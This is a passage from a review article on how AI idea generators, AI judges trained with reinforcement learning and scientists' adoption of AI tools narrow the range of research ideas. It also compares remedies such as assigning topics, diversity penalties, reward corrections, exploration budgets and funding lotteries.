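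The task encourages models to make connections, because it gives them abstracts from a handful of papers and asks for gaps across them. The human authors had no such instruction and knew far more than those abstracts contain. But Chen and colleagues tried other instructions and found the same preference for making connections. Giving two of the models summaries of the full papers also didn't make their ideas more like the human ones.

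Chen and colleagues also found that letting a model reason before answering made its ideas less varied. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 52.2% to 59.1%. By contrast, Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from reasoning models were as varied as those of human authors. Both results could be right, because Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the hypotheses were in content, and ideas on very different subjects can still follow the same template. They also gave models one specific puzzle, which leaves less room to propose connecting papers.

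### What judges reward

The most direct test of whether a judge narrows ideas comes from recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, trained a model on records of past code changes to propose improvements to such systems. They then used reinforcement learning, with a second model as the judge, to predict how much each proposal would help. They repeated this with three judges of different accuracy:

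| Judge's pairwise accuracy | Share of ideas from the most common family of methods |
|---|---|
| 55% | 49.1% |
| 67% | 58.8% |
| 83% | 62.5% |

Here a better judge was associated with more narrowing, although better judges usually reduce over-optimisation. This is probably because some families of methods do score higher on average, and an accurate judge rewards them more consistently. For example, changing the formula that a recommender system is trained to minimise tends to improve results quickly, while modelling a user's several separate interests may improve them only after further work. Balancing the training examples across families made little difference.

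The narrowing was hard to see in the text. During training, measures of variety in wording changed by only 2% to 8%, while measures of variety in methods worsened by 18% to 29%. The trained model also scored higher on the task it had practised but slightly lower on average on other tasks. These results come from only three judges in one field, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

Rewarding ideas for their experimental results doesn't prevent narrowing. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns ideas for training language models into code and runs the experiments. When they used the results as rewards, the generator's average idea improved but its best idea didn't, because it converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. For discovery, the best idea usually matters more than the average.

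*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a general problem in which a trained model keeps producing a few outputs even though others earn nearly the same reward. If one idea earns 0.70 and another 0.69, a generator gets the highest average reward by producing the first one every time.

### What scientists adopt

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper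 cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as many groups working on a popular problem without building on each other's work.

The study measures range as the distance from the centre of a sample to its most distant paper, so one unusual paper can change it a lot. Papers that used AI were also more concentrated on a second measure, which uses the whole distribution. The larger problem is that the study compares these papers with other papers, and papers that share any tool will probably resemble one another. The result therefore doesn't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it would have without AI. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

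They found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plentiful data and had almost no relationship to funding priorities or a topic's earlier impact. If the availability of data explains this pattern, AI that supplies missing data should shift research toward areas that lacked it. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found such a shift with AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions in July 2021, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. Early-stage drug development has shown no such shift so far.

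### Telling the causes apart

Controlled experiments can separate the first two causes. Tang and Yang found less breadth even in ideas from a single prompt, before any judge had selected among them. Zou and colleagues varied the judge's accuracy and saw the concentration change.

The effect of adoption is harder to isolate. Most of the AI in the papers that Hao and colleagues studied consists of older tools, such as image classifiers, that analyse data but don't propose projects. AI-generated ideas therefore can't explain most of the difference they found. It is more likely that researchers chose problems that suit the tools, although some of the difference may arise because papers that use the same tool resemble each other.

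All three causes could have been acting together since the release of ChatGPT. Bao and colleagues report that the range of topics in medical papers briefly widened after 2022 and then shrank. They suggest that scientists' preference for probable, familiar hypotheses could narrow a field even if models' suggestions are as varied as people's. This is plausible, but their survey measured only what scientists said they would pursue. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies that found a small loss of variety when people used AI, and a larger loss in tasks with tighter constraints. None of these studies tracked ideas from generation through evaluation to the projects people started.

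### The value of concentrating effort

Hao and colleagues grant that overlapping work may help with replication and produce solid solutions to core questions sooner. In the example of the ten groups, suppose a result is useful only if at least two groups find it independently. The split that was best before (two, two and six) is then worth only 6.1, less than the 9.9 from putting everyone on the drug. The best split is now five groups on the drug, five on the test and none on the cure, which is worth 14.8. Fields where many findings fail to replicate may therefore need more overlap than the first version of the example suggests.

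Unusual ideas may also be worse. In the blind review by Zhong and colleagues, reviewers rated AI proposals that resembled no human paper as less likely to succeed. A generator could easily increase variety by proposing things that won't work, so any remedy for narrowing has to preserve quality too.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to assign topics. Zhong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents write as many proposals about automated research as there were human papers in the area. The human papers covered 200 kinds of task. The proposals covered 36 when the agents had no assigned topics, and only 39 when they were also told how crowded each direction was. Assigning topics raised the number to 125, and it rose to 192 when the agents could also read one another's earlier proposals.

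Another approach is to choose ideas as a set. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, generated five ideas for each of 95 AI researchers and then picked one per person by the highest value of

fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest idea already picked

Fit is a language model's rating of how well an idea suits the researcher. An idea with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.90 to one already picked scores 0.62. An idea with a fit of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.68, so it ranks higher.

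Compared with giving everyone their best-fitting idea, the penalty lowered the average similarity between each idea and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608, while average fit barely changed (0.774 to 0.773). The fit result is less certain because the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the ideas and rated their fit. When each researcher got their best-fitting idea, a stronger generator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced more similar ideas (0.689). In a blind comparison, 16 researchers more often preferred the new method's sets for coverage, distinctness and quality. But the alternative was a simpler system that generated one idea per person from less information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

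Developers can also correct the reward during training. Zou and colleagues deduct points from ideas in families that usually score well:

corrected reward = reward − β × s × φ

Here φ is how far the family's usual reward is above average, in standard deviations, s is the spread of rewards in the current group of ideas, and β sets the strength of the correction. The best idea from each family is exempt, so a strong idea isn't penalized for belonging to a popular family. When the team implemented the ideas, the success rate for a single idea was 69% with the correction and 68% without it. With three ideas, it was 83% with the correction and 79% without it. More variety would be expected to produce a larger gain with three ideas, but both differences are small.

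Reserving part of a budget for exploration also has some support. After a first round of new ideas, Si and colleagues devoted half of the next batch to ideas unlike earlier ones and half to variations on successes, then gradually reduced the exploratory share. In a test of ways to train a small language model faster, this search found better methods than picking the best of the same number of independently generated ideas. But the search also used results from earlier experiments, so exploration may not explain the advantage. Two of the three models they tested stopped improving early despite the exploration.

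In a partial lottery, a funder rejects proposals below some standard and draws the winners at random from the rest. When reviewers can barely distinguish the better proposals, a draw loses little accuracy and keeps any preference the reviewers share out of the final choice. None of the studies described here tested a lottery on research ideas, but the original example, in which one success is enough, suggests how it might work. Drawing a direction at random for each of the ten groups gives an expected total of 25.3, much better than assigning all ten to the drug. If the funder first rejected any direction with less than a 10% chance of success, nobody would work on the cure, and the total would fall to 18.4.
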